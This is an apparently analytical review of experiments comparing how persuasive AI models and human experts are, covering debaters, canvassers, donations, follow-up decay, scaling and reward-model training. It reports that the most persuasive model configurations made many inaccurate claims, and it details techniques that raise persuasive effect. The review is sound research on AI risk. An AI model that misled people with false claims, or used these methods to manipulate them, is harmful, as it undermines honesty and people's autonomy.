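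Participants' ratings support the same conclusion. The restrictions lowered their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about 4 or 5 claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. They may have picked better facts or used them at better moments. The claims weren't always true. Some models were more accurate than the humans on average, while others were much less so.

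An earlier study of written messages fits the idea that humans do better when length is equal. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), eight American political consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length, and 4,955 people took part.

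GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the consultants only on right-wing messages, where it led by about 3 to 6 points. The two were about equally persuasive on left-wing messages. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs, although their right-wing messages weren't any shorter. Consultants often work in teams and spend weeks on a campaign, so a single paragraph written alone probably doesn't show them at their best.

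This only weakly supports the view that experts can match an AI when they write the same amount and believe what they are writing, since GPT-4 is much older than most of the models in the 2025–26 experiment and readers couldn't reply to the messages.

### Donations to charity

The fourth study measured donations, because a change in attitude doesn't necessarily lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

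Compared with the control group, the AI increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 points. Each point is one penny per person. The figures in an earlier version of the paper were 17.2 and 6.4 points. In both versions, the AI's effect was about three times the canvassers'. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more on average.

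The ratio between the AI's and the canvassers' results is less certain than the gap between them. In the earlier version, the interval for the canvassers ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. The AI would have raised less than twice as much as the canvassers if their true effect were 12 points, but more than ten times as much if it were 2 points.

The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on everything else the researchers thought might lead people to give, including how much it stirred their emotions and how much it got them to plan a donation. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had decided to donate may simply have felt more positive about whoever asked them.

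The canvassers were working under conditions that were unusual for them. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each, whereas these participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received. The canvassers also couldn't rely on the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face. The result is good evidence that AI can raise more money than canvassers when both use text, but it is little evidence of who would raise more at the door.

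### What remained after several months

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. The median delay was 10 months for the first two studies, 5 months for the canvassers' attitude study and 4.5 months for the donation study. People rated the policies again, and those from the donation study received a new £1 bonus to keep or donate.

The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

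Kalla and Broockman found similar decay in political canvassing, where a 6-point effect in Ohio had vanished by election day. A persuader's gain right after a conversation can therefore greatly overstate what remains by the time someone votes. A persuader who can talk to the same people repeatedly, as Coughlin did on the radio, may do better in the long run than a more persuasive one who meets them once.

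### An audience with money at stake

Participants in the policy conversations lost nothing if they changed their minds for a bad reason. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on people who had a financial reason to resist it. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Persuaders tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

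Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was pushing 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The rates were 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans when that answer was correct, and 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans when it was wrong.

Someone who ignored the persuader would choose the persuader's answer about half the time, because the software was equally likely to pick a right or a wrong answer. The persuasive effect was therefore about 17.5 points for Claude and 10 points for humans, which makes Claude's effect 1.8 times as large. The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific participants, so the closest comparison is with the random laypeople in the policy conversations, whom the AI beat by a factor of almost three.

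The quiz results also hint that differences in skill between human persuaders are fairly modest. Every quiz taker in one group faced the same model, Claude, while those in the other faced 354 different people. If those people varied a lot in skill, scores should have been more spread out in the second group, but the standard deviation was 20.2 points with Claude and 19.4 with humans. This is a crude test that could easily miss a spread of 5 points between persuaders.

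Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues think people grew wary once they discovered the AI was unreliable. Participants in the policy conversations couldn't discover this in the same way, because they received no score from which to learn that they had been misled.

### The people and settings left out

Text chats put humans at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, whereas people typically speak at around 150. An expert speaking aloud could therefore offer several times as much information in 14 minutes. But the listener couldn't skim it, and an AI can speak too. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

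The persuaders and participants were strangers, so the persuaders lacked one of the main advantages humans have outside the laboratory, an existing relationship with the listener. Patients may listen to a doctor they have known for years, and voters may listen to a friend who texts them before an election. Even an AI that outperforms strangers might be less persuasive than someone the listener already trusts.

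The participants had also agreed to take part in research for about £12 an hour, so unlike most voters and customers, they had a reason to read what their partner wrote. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-argues experts in studies like this one but denies that the result carries over to the real world, because an AI can't make people listen. This criticism applies to the human results too. A debater who moves paid participants by 8 points would presumably move far fewer people on a busy street, and a canvasser who is good at stopping passers-by couldn't use that skill in the experiment.

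No group consisted of experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such people might do better. Champion debaters are used to impressing judges, and fundraisers to making a short request in person, so people who have spent twenty years changing the minds of reluctant clients might be better suited to the task. The best of them would be hard to recruit at the debaters' pay, which for their first attempt was £30 an hour plus an average of £159 in bonuses.

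## How far the top stands above the average across the cases

The studies measure results in different units, such as cars sold and points on a rating scale. So that these debaters can be compared with auctioneers, lawyers and salespeople, the table below gives the spread between persuaders as a percentage of the average result, and the best persuader's result as a multiple of the average.

| Persuaders | What researchers measured | Comparable audiences? | Average | Spread, % of average | Best ÷ average |
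|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 car auctioneers | Cars sold | Mostly | 53% | 4% | 1.1 |
| 180 appointed lawyers, Texas | Charges dismissed | Yes | 53% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 76 public defenders, Las Vegas | Clients who avoided jail or prison | Yes | 61% | 7% | 1.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Attitude change in a text chat | Yes | 8.3 points | 8% (0–24%) | 1.2 (up to 1.6) |
| 132 random laypeople | Attitude change in a text chat | Yes | 4.7 points | 21–43% | 1.6–2.1 |
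| Call-centre agents with random calls | Revenue per call | Yes | About $57 | 30% | 1.9 (best of 60) |
| Novice and proficient telephone sellers | Purchases | Yes | | | |
| 24 referendum canvassers | Intention to vote Yes | Yes | 10 points | | |
| São Tomé discussion leaders | Groups' conclusions | Yes | | | |
| Student negotiators | Points earned | Yes | | | |
| Reddit debaters | Comments that changed a view | No | About 1% | | |
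| Hitler | Nazi vote near his speeches | Partly | −2.3 to +1.2 points | | |
| Coughlin | Votes Roosevelt lost per 100 regular listeners | Mostly | About 20 | | |
| 75 bank tellers | Sales in a month | Unknown | | 42–45% | 1.8–2.0 |
| 244 shop assistants | Sales in a month | Unknown | | 47% | 2.6 |
| 71 call-centre employees | Sales in 7 weeks | Unknown | 131 sales | 88% | 3.3 |
| 219 call-centre employees | Revenue per hour over 3 months | Unknown | | 90% | 4.6 |
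| 101 fundraising callers | Money raised in 2 weeks | Unknown | | 148% | 9.2 |

(In the first six rows, the last column is an estimate that assumes a bell curve, or a lognormal for revenue per call. In the last five, it is the actual top seller, and the spread includes chance. The table omits most average sales totals because they depend on each employer's products and prices.)

### Single encounters and sales totals

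The table mostly supports the hypothesis that persuaders differ little per encounter when they face comparable audiences, but differ much more in total output. The spread is 4% to 43% of the average where audiences were comparable, and 42% to 148% in the sales records.

Part of this difference comes from the measures, though. Most of the small spreads are in success rates, which can't exceed 100%, while most of the large ones are in sales or money.

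Comparing revenue with revenue is fairer. If skill varied as much among the 219 call-centre employees as among the agents who received random calls, it would explain only about a tenth of the variance in the employees' revenue per hour.

The hypothesis is weakest on careers, because none of these sales totals covers more than three months. Longer records would reflect less luck but more cumulative advantage, so we can't tell whether their totals would be more or less equal. Even a whole career doesn't necessarily produce people dozens of times better than their colleagues. In science, Daniel and Todd estimate that the most prolific 1% of researchers with long careers write 4.0% of the papers, while the most cited 1% receive about 7% of the citations. For cooks and similar workers, a bell curve fitted to output gives the top 1% of workers 3.7% of the total.

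Persuaders' total effects can become much more unequal when their audiences differ in size. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are to each viewer. Radio likewise gave Coughlin a much larger audience than a canvasser has.

### How the baseline changes the ratio

The best auctioneer sells 58% of the cars, about 5 percentage points more than the average auctioneer, who sells 53%. Coached elite debaters shift attitudes by 9.7 points, about 5 points more than the average layperson, who shifts them by 4.7. Although the leads are almost equal in points, the best auctioneer's sales rate is 1.1 times the average, while the debaters' effect is 2.1 times the average layperson's.

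The ratios differ because only the debaters' study subtracted what would have happened anyway. Let b be the result without any persuader, a the average persuader's effect, and d the best persuader's lead over the average. Then:

ratio of success rates = (b + a + d) / (b + a)

ratio of persuasive effects = (a + d) / a

If 43% of the cars would have sold without an auctioneer, as assumed earlier, the spread between auctioneers would be 22% of their average effect. That is within the range for random laypeople, so auctioneers may differ about as much in persuasive effect as the people in the text chats.

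The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The debaters' ratio of 2.1 compares champions with ordinary members of the public, while the auctioneer's ratio compares professionals with each other. The best elite debater is probably only about 1.2 times as persuasive as the average elite debater, though the data are consistent with a ratio as high as 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report a raw success rate, which makes the human groups look more alike. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, between 24% and 34% supported it after the conversation, depending on the human group they talked to. The highest rate is 1.4 times the lowest. But if 15% would have switched after a neutral chat, the effects would be 19 points for the highest group and 9 for the lowest, a ratio of 2.1.

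We can also count failures. The average auctioneer leaves 47% of cars unsold and the best leaves about 42%, a reduction of 11%. This is close to the increase in cars sold because the average sale rate is near one half. When most cars sell, the two figures can be very different, as they are in some of the sales at the second company that Lacetera and colleagues studied:

| Sale | Average sold | Best auctioneer | Increase in cars sold | Reduction in unsold cars |
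|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site, best of 60 | 53% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Second company, dealers' cars, best of 24 | 37% | 46% | 23% | 14% |
| Second company, cars also offered online, best of 16 | 78% | 93% | 19% | 68% |

(These figures assume bell curves.)

In the online sales, the best auctioneer would sell only 1.2 times as many cars as the average but leave about a third as many unsold. The true gap is probably smaller, because the second company's figures aren't corrected for noise. Most of the cars in the online sales also came from rental and leasing firms, which often choose their own auctioneers.

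Ratios mean little when the average effect is close to zero, as it was for canvassers in general elections and for the text chats after 5 to 10 months. By then, the human persuaders' average effect in the chats had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. Daniel and Todd warn of a similar problem with the share of output produced by the top 1%. If some people have negative effects, they pull the total towards zero and inflate the top 1%'s share, even when the tail isn't heavy.

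The spreads are fairly similar in points. They are about 2 for the main site's auctioneers and the Texas lawyers, about 4 for the Las Vegas defenders, and probably no more than 2 for debaters and laypeople. A point of attitude change isn't equivalent to a point of cars sold, but none of these cases suggests that persuaders typically differ by tens of points in a single encounter.

### Novices, discussion leaders and bank tellers

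The telephone sellers in *Machines vs. Humans* fit the hypothesis badly, because proficient workers sold about four times as much as inexperienced ones in single calls to comparable customers. A sales force with equal numbers of each would have a spread of 60% of the average, which is wider than the spread in the shop assistants' monthly totals.

But the proficient workers in that sales force would sell only 1.6 times the average. The spread is wide because half the sellers do badly, so it doesn't show that anyone is exceptionally good. The small spreads for auctioneers and lawyers come from people who had already trained and kept their jobs, so the hypothesis works best for experienced persuaders.

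The São Tomé discussion leaders whom Humphreys and colleagues studied also fit badly, with a standard deviation of about 34 points. Their spread is blank in the table because they may have argued for different conclusions, so there is no average persuasive effect to divide the standard deviation by.

Bank tellers are an exception in the other direction, because their monthly sales totals vary about as little as results from some single encounters. This may be because tellers can sell only to customers who come to the counter, which would limit how much hard work or a good reputation could increase their sales.

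### Performance predicted in advance

Daniel and Todd distinguish performance observed afterwards ("ex-post") from performance predicted in advance ("ex-ante"). Our best forecasts for different people can be nearly equal even when their eventual results are extremely unequal.

Suppose 100 equally skilled fundraisers each bring in $10,000 a year and have a 1% chance each year of meeting someone who gives another $1 million. In a typical year, one fundraiser raises slightly more than half of all the money, but the best forecast for each is still $20,000. Although the results have a heavy tail, a charity couldn't raise more by choosing among these fundraisers more carefully, because they are equally skilled.

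Real persuaders' past results usually predict their later results to some extent. Auctioneers' sale rates in 2007–2009 and 2010–2013 have a correlation of about 0.6, so the leader in the first period should be about 3 points above average in the second, instead of about 5.

Success may also depend on the setting. At the second company, 11 auctioneers worked in both ordinary dealer sales and sales with online bidders. Those who did well in one kind of sale didn't clearly do well in the other, though 11 people are too few to rule out a strong relationship.

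The text-persuasion tournament is a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues modelled it on research into "superforecasters", people who consistently do better than others in prediction contests. The winners later shifted new participants' views 1.5 times as much as random laypeople did. The researchers could therefore identify an above-average group in advance, though pay and practice may explain part of the lead.

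A persuader's lead can be predictable and still come from a rich territory or a famous name. We can attribute the lead to skill only if the same people stay ahead after they swap territories or hide their names.

The measures in the table that come closest to passing this test have thin or moderate tails. One is auctioneers' sale rates, where the best performer is at about 1.1 times the average. Another is revenue per randomly routed call, where the best performer is at about twice the average. It comes close to passing because shrinkage has already removed the noise. The heaviest tails are in the call-centre and fundraising totals, where no one has checked whether the leaders would keep their lead with other people's customers.

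Science is the one field where Daniel and Todd find clear evidence that performance predicted in advance has a heavy tail. Past citations predict future citations and major awards, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Citations could partly reflect fame, but Olympiad contestants are teenagers who don't yet have a scientific reputation. A similar test for persuasion would score people before their careers began and follow them for decades. Daniel and Todd point out that a correlation between success and intelligence or some other trait is compatible with both thin and heavy tails, so finding one would not be enough.

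### Rare people and long tasks

The case for a heavy tail in skill is strongest for people and tasks that these studies didn't include. About 1,300 persuaders faced comparable audiences in the auction, call-centre, court, referendum and text-chat studies. If one persuader in 10,000 were ten times as good as the average, there would be only about a 12% chance that the 1,300 included one, and the data on everyone else would look the same whether or not such persuaders existed.

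The elite debaters weaken this argument slightly, because competitions had already picked them from a much larger group. But debating competitions may not select the people who are best at changing minds. There is also no sign of a single exceptional performer among the auctioneers. The highest of the 60 sale-rate estimates in the plot by Lacetera and colleagues is at most about 6 points above average, close to what a bell curve predicts.

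Even a small chance of a heavy tail greatly raises how much we should expect from the best persuaders. Suppose we are 95% confident that persuasive output follows a bell curve under which the best of 1,000 people is 1.3 times the average, and 5% confident that it follows a Pareto distribution under which the best is 28 times the average. The expected multiple is then 2.6, twice that of the bell curve alone. Daniel and Todd make this argument for performance in general, but say we should move only part of the way towards assuming heavy tails, and less far when we think they are unlikely.

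The gap between the best persuaders and the average might also be larger when persuasion takes months than in a 14-minute chat. Suppose a merger needs the approval of ten people, any of whom can block it. A typical negotiator wins over each person half the time, and the standard deviation between negotiators is 5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 negotiators would win over each person about 66% of the time, only 1.3 times the typical rate. But this negotiator would get all ten approvals 1.6% of the time, about 16 times as often as the typical negotiator, who would get them 0.1% of the time.

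This heavy tail would come from skill, so a firm that could measure skill accurately could predict it. Skill would be hard to see in anyone's record, though, because even the best negotiator would fail about 98 times in 100.

Long tasks also leave more time for cumulative advantage, which Daniel and Todd suggest is one reason tails tend to be heavier in more elite groups.

Extra time can also shrink the best persuaders' lead when they need only one success. If the two negotiators had ten independent chances to win over a single person, both would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, at the Chinese lender, the shortfall from an inexperienced first caller mostly disappeared after further calls. So months of work could make the best persuaders' lead much larger or almost erase it, depending on whether they need every approval or just one.

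## What the human ceiling implies for superhuman persuasion

Among experienced persuaders who face comparable audiences, the best usually do only modestly better than average. People have used evidence about the human ceiling to argue both that AI could become far more persuasive than anyone alive and that it couldn't.

### Two arguments from the human ceiling

The headroom argument starts from exceptional people:

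1. The most persuasive people change minds far more than ordinary people do.
2. Human minds can therefore be moved at least that far by words.
3. An AI could learn to produce such words, with more practice and data than any person has.
4. So an AI could match the best humans and probably surpass them.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes treats the most charismatic humans as a "lower bound" for what is possible, provided they know a lot about their target and have plenty of time. She expects that bound to be high, and suggests measuring it by how well the best politicians canvass in person or by how much people's views change under a spouse's influence.

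Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in an October 2023 post that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In the post as Lee (2023) quotes it in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, he doesn't base the prediction on human talent or give any other reason for it.

The plateau argument starts from the narrow gap between good persuaders and the best:

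1. With comparable audiences, the best humans barely beat the average.
2. If extra skill could move people much further, the best humans would have pulled ahead.
3. So extra skill buys little, and an AI with more of it would gain little.

Sceptics tend to reach this conclusion by arguing instead that people are hard to persuade. Barnes lists several such doubts about her own case. Our ancestors probably evolved to resist manipulation as well as to practise it, so there shouldn't be many easy ways to manipulate people. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, which would be surprising if brief exposure to the right message could convert people.

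Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* contains a similar exchange. It quotes Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, imagining a system that finds the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. In that world, people couldn't join a discussion without risking their values. The reply is that most people may already live in that world, and may have learned to dismiss clever arguments and look at who is making them.

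### Limits of persuaders and limits of audiences

Neither argument explains why human persuaders get such similar results. The persuaders may share the same limits, such as typing speed, memory for facts and attention span. If so, an AI without those limits could outperform all of them, just as a cyclist can cover a marathon course in about half the time of elite runners, who finish within a few per cent of each other.

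Alternatively, the audience may set the limit. Suppose only 15 of every 100 voters are open to changing their minds, and good canvassers already win over 12 to 14 of them. The canvassers will get similar results, and even a perfect persuader will win over only one more voter per 100 than the best canvasser.

We can tell these explanations apart by testing a persuader without the human limits. If the audience is the obstacle, that persuader should stop at the same level as humans. In the 2025–26 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI exceeded that level, moving people by 13.9 points, compared with 9.7 for coached debaters. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, versus 24–34% in the human groups.

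This is strong evidence against an audience limit near 10 points in that setting, and it undermines the second premise of the plateau argument. The best human persuaders can get similar results even when the audience could be persuaded much further. But there may be a limit a little higher, since 52% of the initial opponents still didn't support the policy after talking to the AI.

The limit could also be much lower in other settings, as canvassers' tiny effects in American general elections suggest. An AI's success in arguing about the British state pension age doesn't show that it would persuade those voters much better than canvassers do.

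The headroom argument is no stronger, even though its conclusion was right for these text chats. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, but there was no sign that some humans were already far more persuasive than the rest. Altman's prediction also fits this result, since few people would call ChatGPT-4o, one of the models used, superhuman in general.

The evidence here only partly supports the evolutionary argument that people resist manipulation. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If people have good defences against manipulation, spotting false claims in an unfamiliar policy debate doesn't seem to be one of them. They may rely more on ignoring strangers, which is harder when they are being paid to have the conversation.

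### Speed, knowledge and stamina

Speed looks like the most important of the limits that humans share. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, even though it had slightly more opportunity to persuade. The AI averaged 6.4 turns of 55 words, or about 350 words per conversation, while the debaters averaged 4.7 turns of 59 words, or about 280. So the debaters were probably at least as persuasive per word.

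The role of knowledge is less clear, since the slowed-down AI made more factual claims than the debaters but gained no visible advantage from them. Stamina didn't seem to matter in this experiment, since the human persuaders' results didn't decline over a run of conversations.

A statistical comparison also suggests that the AI's lead comes from making more factual claims. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and humans. The adjusted difference was 0.9 points in the AI's favour (interval −1.1 to 3.0) when they left out the slowed-down AI, and 1.4 points in the humans' favour (−0.1 to 3.0) when they included it. This is weaker evidence than the tie because the researchers didn't randomise the number of claims directly.

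There is little sign that the AI had discovered a new kind of persuasive skill. Humans could perhaps close some of the gap with better tools. The software stopped debaters from pasting text, but a campaign could give its staff a library of 300-word replies to choose from. Whether that would count as a higher human ceiling depends partly on how the ceiling is defined.

Volume also has a limit, because people have to read what the AI writes. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words per message over 6.5 turns). Reading that much takes about 8 minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Tripling the text would require about 24 minutes of reading.

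Adding more claims also seems to have diminishing returns. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to 37 raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. If that pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims per conversation, so a much larger effect would probably require something other than more text.

### One lead in several units

The AI's lead over the coached debaters sounds enormous or modest depending on the unit:

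| Measure of the lead | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in persuasive effect | About 4 points |
| Ratio of persuasive effects | 1.4 |
| Standard deviations between debaters, if their spread is 0.7 points | 6 |
| Standard deviations between debaters, if their spread is 2 points | 2 |
| Chance that a random AI conversation beats a random debater conversation | 57% |

(The last row assumes bell curves and a standard deviation of 17.5 points for the outcome of a single conversation.)

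If debating skill follows a bell curve, only about one debater in a billion would be six standard deviations or more above the mean. If adult men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man six standard deviations above the mean would be 217 cm tall, which is only 1.24 times the average height.

The figure of six is also unreliable because it comes from dividing the lead in points by the spread, which is small and uncertain. The lead in points is the same whichever estimate of the spread is right.

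The 57% is low because the results of single conversations are noisy. Over 10,000 conversations, the AI would produce about 40,000 more points of attitude change than the debaters.

For most practical purposes, the difference in points is the figure to use. A campaign that wants to know how many people will change their minds doesn't need to know how rare such a persuader would be among debaters.

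### Percentile thresholds

OpenAI once used human percentiles to judge how dangerous its models' persuasive abilities were. Its *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on the o1 model, describes a test that used posts from r/ChangeMyView and human replies that had proved persuasive. Models wrote replies to the same posts, and human graders rated both sets of replies from 1 to 5. Graders did not have to be persuaded themselves to give a high rating. A model's percentile was the chance that a random reply from the model got a higher rating than a random human reply.

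GPT-4o and the three o1 models all scored at about the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th and rated o1's persuasion risk as medium.

A threshold like this says little about how far minds move. Suppose human persuaders average 8.3 points, as the uncoached elite debaters did, and their skill follows a bell curve. The effect at each percentile depends on how much they differ:

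| Spread between persuaders | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8.3 points | 9.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 2 points | 8.3 points | 11.6 points | 14.5 points |
| 10 points | 8.3 points | 24.7 points | 39.2 points |

With a spread of 0.7 points, an AI could go from average to the 95th percentile by gaining just over 1 point, and another point would take it past 99.9% of persuaders. With a spread of 10 points, it would need to gain 16 points to reach the 95th percentile. A regulator who knew only that an AI had reached the 95th percentile couldn't tell whether its effect was negligibly larger than average or nearly three times as large.

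Percentiles also stop being informative once an AI has passed nearly everyone. If the spread is 0.7 points, an AI that moves people by 11 points and one that moves them by 40 are both above the 99.9th percentile, but the second would be far more dangerous.

OpenAI's measure was also flawed because it compared single replies instead of people. If graders gave 10% of human replies the top rating, a model that always got the top rating would beat only 90% of them and tie with the rest, so it could miss the 95% threshold however good it was. A comparison based on attitude change would have the opposite weakness, because noise would hide real differences. By that method, the AI that beat the coached debaters would be at only the 57th percentile.

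A better threshold would give the persuasive effect in points for a given audience and conversation length, alongside the effect expert humans achieve under the same conditions.

### Gains from scale, training and prompting

If the human ceiling is a poor guide to how persuasive AI can become, what has made AI more persuasive so far may be a better one. The largest study of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The study measured attitudes in much the same way as the later experiment with debaters.

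Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points (interval 1.1 to 2.1) for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, so differences in fine-tuning don't explain it.

Raising a model's persuasive effect by one point takes about 4.3 times as much computing power, so each extra point requires a larger increase than the last. Doubling the leading models' 10.6-point effect through scale alone would take nearly 5 million times as much computing power, if the trend held that far.

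Later training, known as post-training, made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the predicted gain from making a leading model 100 times larger.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The AI then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of leading commercial ones. Training models just to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

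Instructions mattered about as much. A model told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing personal experiences. People may respond better to these methods when another person uses them.

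Tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. This is some evidence against Wei Dai's worry about arguments built for a particular target. However, the models had only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party, which is far less than Barnes's charismatic human with "lots of data" would have.

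Combining the best model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimated effect was 26.1 points. These most persuasive versions made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Inaccuracy probably didn't make them more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up didn't increase its effect.

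There are several signs that the gains are slowing:

- Among commercial models, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.
- The reward model helped the most persuasive models least.
- In another OpenAI test, people preferred o1's political messages to GPT-4o's only 47% of the time, even though o1 was the newer model and better at reasoning.
- The newer models that faced the debaters in 2025–26 had an effect of 13.9 points, no higher than the 15.9 estimated for the best combination in 2025. The issues and control groups differed, so this comparison is loose.

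None of this shows that progress has stopped. Persuasiveness jumped between two versions of GPT-4o without any increase in model size, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that their reward model would have done better if it could also have chosen between strategies. They expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future, but mention theories, including the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's, that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. The evidence so far suggests gradual improvement rather than a hard limit or a rapid acceleration.

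### AI debt collectors

The main contrary evidence comes from Choi and colleagues' study of a Chinese lender, where AI callers did worse than humans at getting late borrowers to repay. The lender kept AI callers on nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less, but passed larger ones to humans within six days. Borrowers just below and just above that line should be very similar, so a difference in repayment probably comes from who called them. After a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money. After a year, the gap was still about 5 points.

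The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. For the first five days, AI callers handled half the cases and humans handled the other half. Once humans took over the AI's cases, the gap fell from 12 points to 2 by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, and it barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

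Part of the initial gap came from effort, since humans called borrowers nearly one more time per day than the AI did. But even on the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would repay, and 18 points less likely to repay that day. They were also less likely to keep the promises they made to the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less guilty about breaking a promise to a machine.

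If that is right, the headroom argument has a weak step. A person's words may work partly because a person says them. An AI could repeat a human collector's call word for word and still collect less money, just as an ordinary canvasser reading the candidate's script can't match the effect of a visit from the candidate.

The result also fits the idea that the AI's lead in text comes from the amount of information it provides. An AI can write 300 words in a second, but on the phone it is limited to the speed of speech. A borrower who already knows about the debt also has little use for 37 facts about it.

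However, these callers were much more primitive than current AI. The lender upgraded them five times during the study, mainly to improve how well they understood speech. The most important upgrade, made between August and October 2021, before ChatGPT existed, added 3 percentage points to the amount collected by day 5. That is a quarter of the 12-point gap in the randomised experiment. The AI's conversations were also 31 seconds shorter on average, perhaps because it couldn't handle complicated situations.

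The study therefore shows only that some requests were hard for the AI of 2021. In the donation study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about three times as much as professional canvassers, so a modern AI can get people to give up money, at least small amounts and when they don't know what they are talking to. Repeating the lender's experiment with current voice models would show how much of the gap came from poor technology and how much from borrowers' attitude to machines.

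### Skill per conversation and number of conversations

An AI doesn't need to be superhuman in any single conversation to have a superhuman total effect on opinion. If it were half as persuasive as a coached debater but held 1,000 times as many conversations, its total effect would be 500 times as large. Barnes similarly argues that human persuasion is limited mainly by the time available for personal conversations, so AI could have a very large effect on opinion without exceeding human skill.

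A million 14-minute conversations would take human persuaders about 233,000 hours, or 130 years of full-time work for one person. An AI system can hold many of them at once. Radio gave Coughlin a similar advantage over canvassers, but he couldn't answer each listener's objections.

Even with an AI persuader, a million people would have to spend 14 minutes each on a political argument, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many would do so without being paid. The total effect is the number of conversations multiplied by the effect of each, so an AI that is 1.4 times as persuasive as an expert will have a smaller total effect if only half as many people listen to it.

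But people already choose to talk to chatbots about other things. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions do so every week, and some of the conversations touch on politics. Chatbots could therefore persuade people without anyone running a campaign. According to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

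Repeated conversations might also counteract forgetting. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If people had one conversation a month, each adding 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the effect would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. Nobody knows whether the effects add up like this, since a second conversation may mostly repeat the first.

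Little remains of the AI's lead over human persuaders months later if the persuasion isn't repeated. In the follow-up to the debater experiment, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders' effect (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

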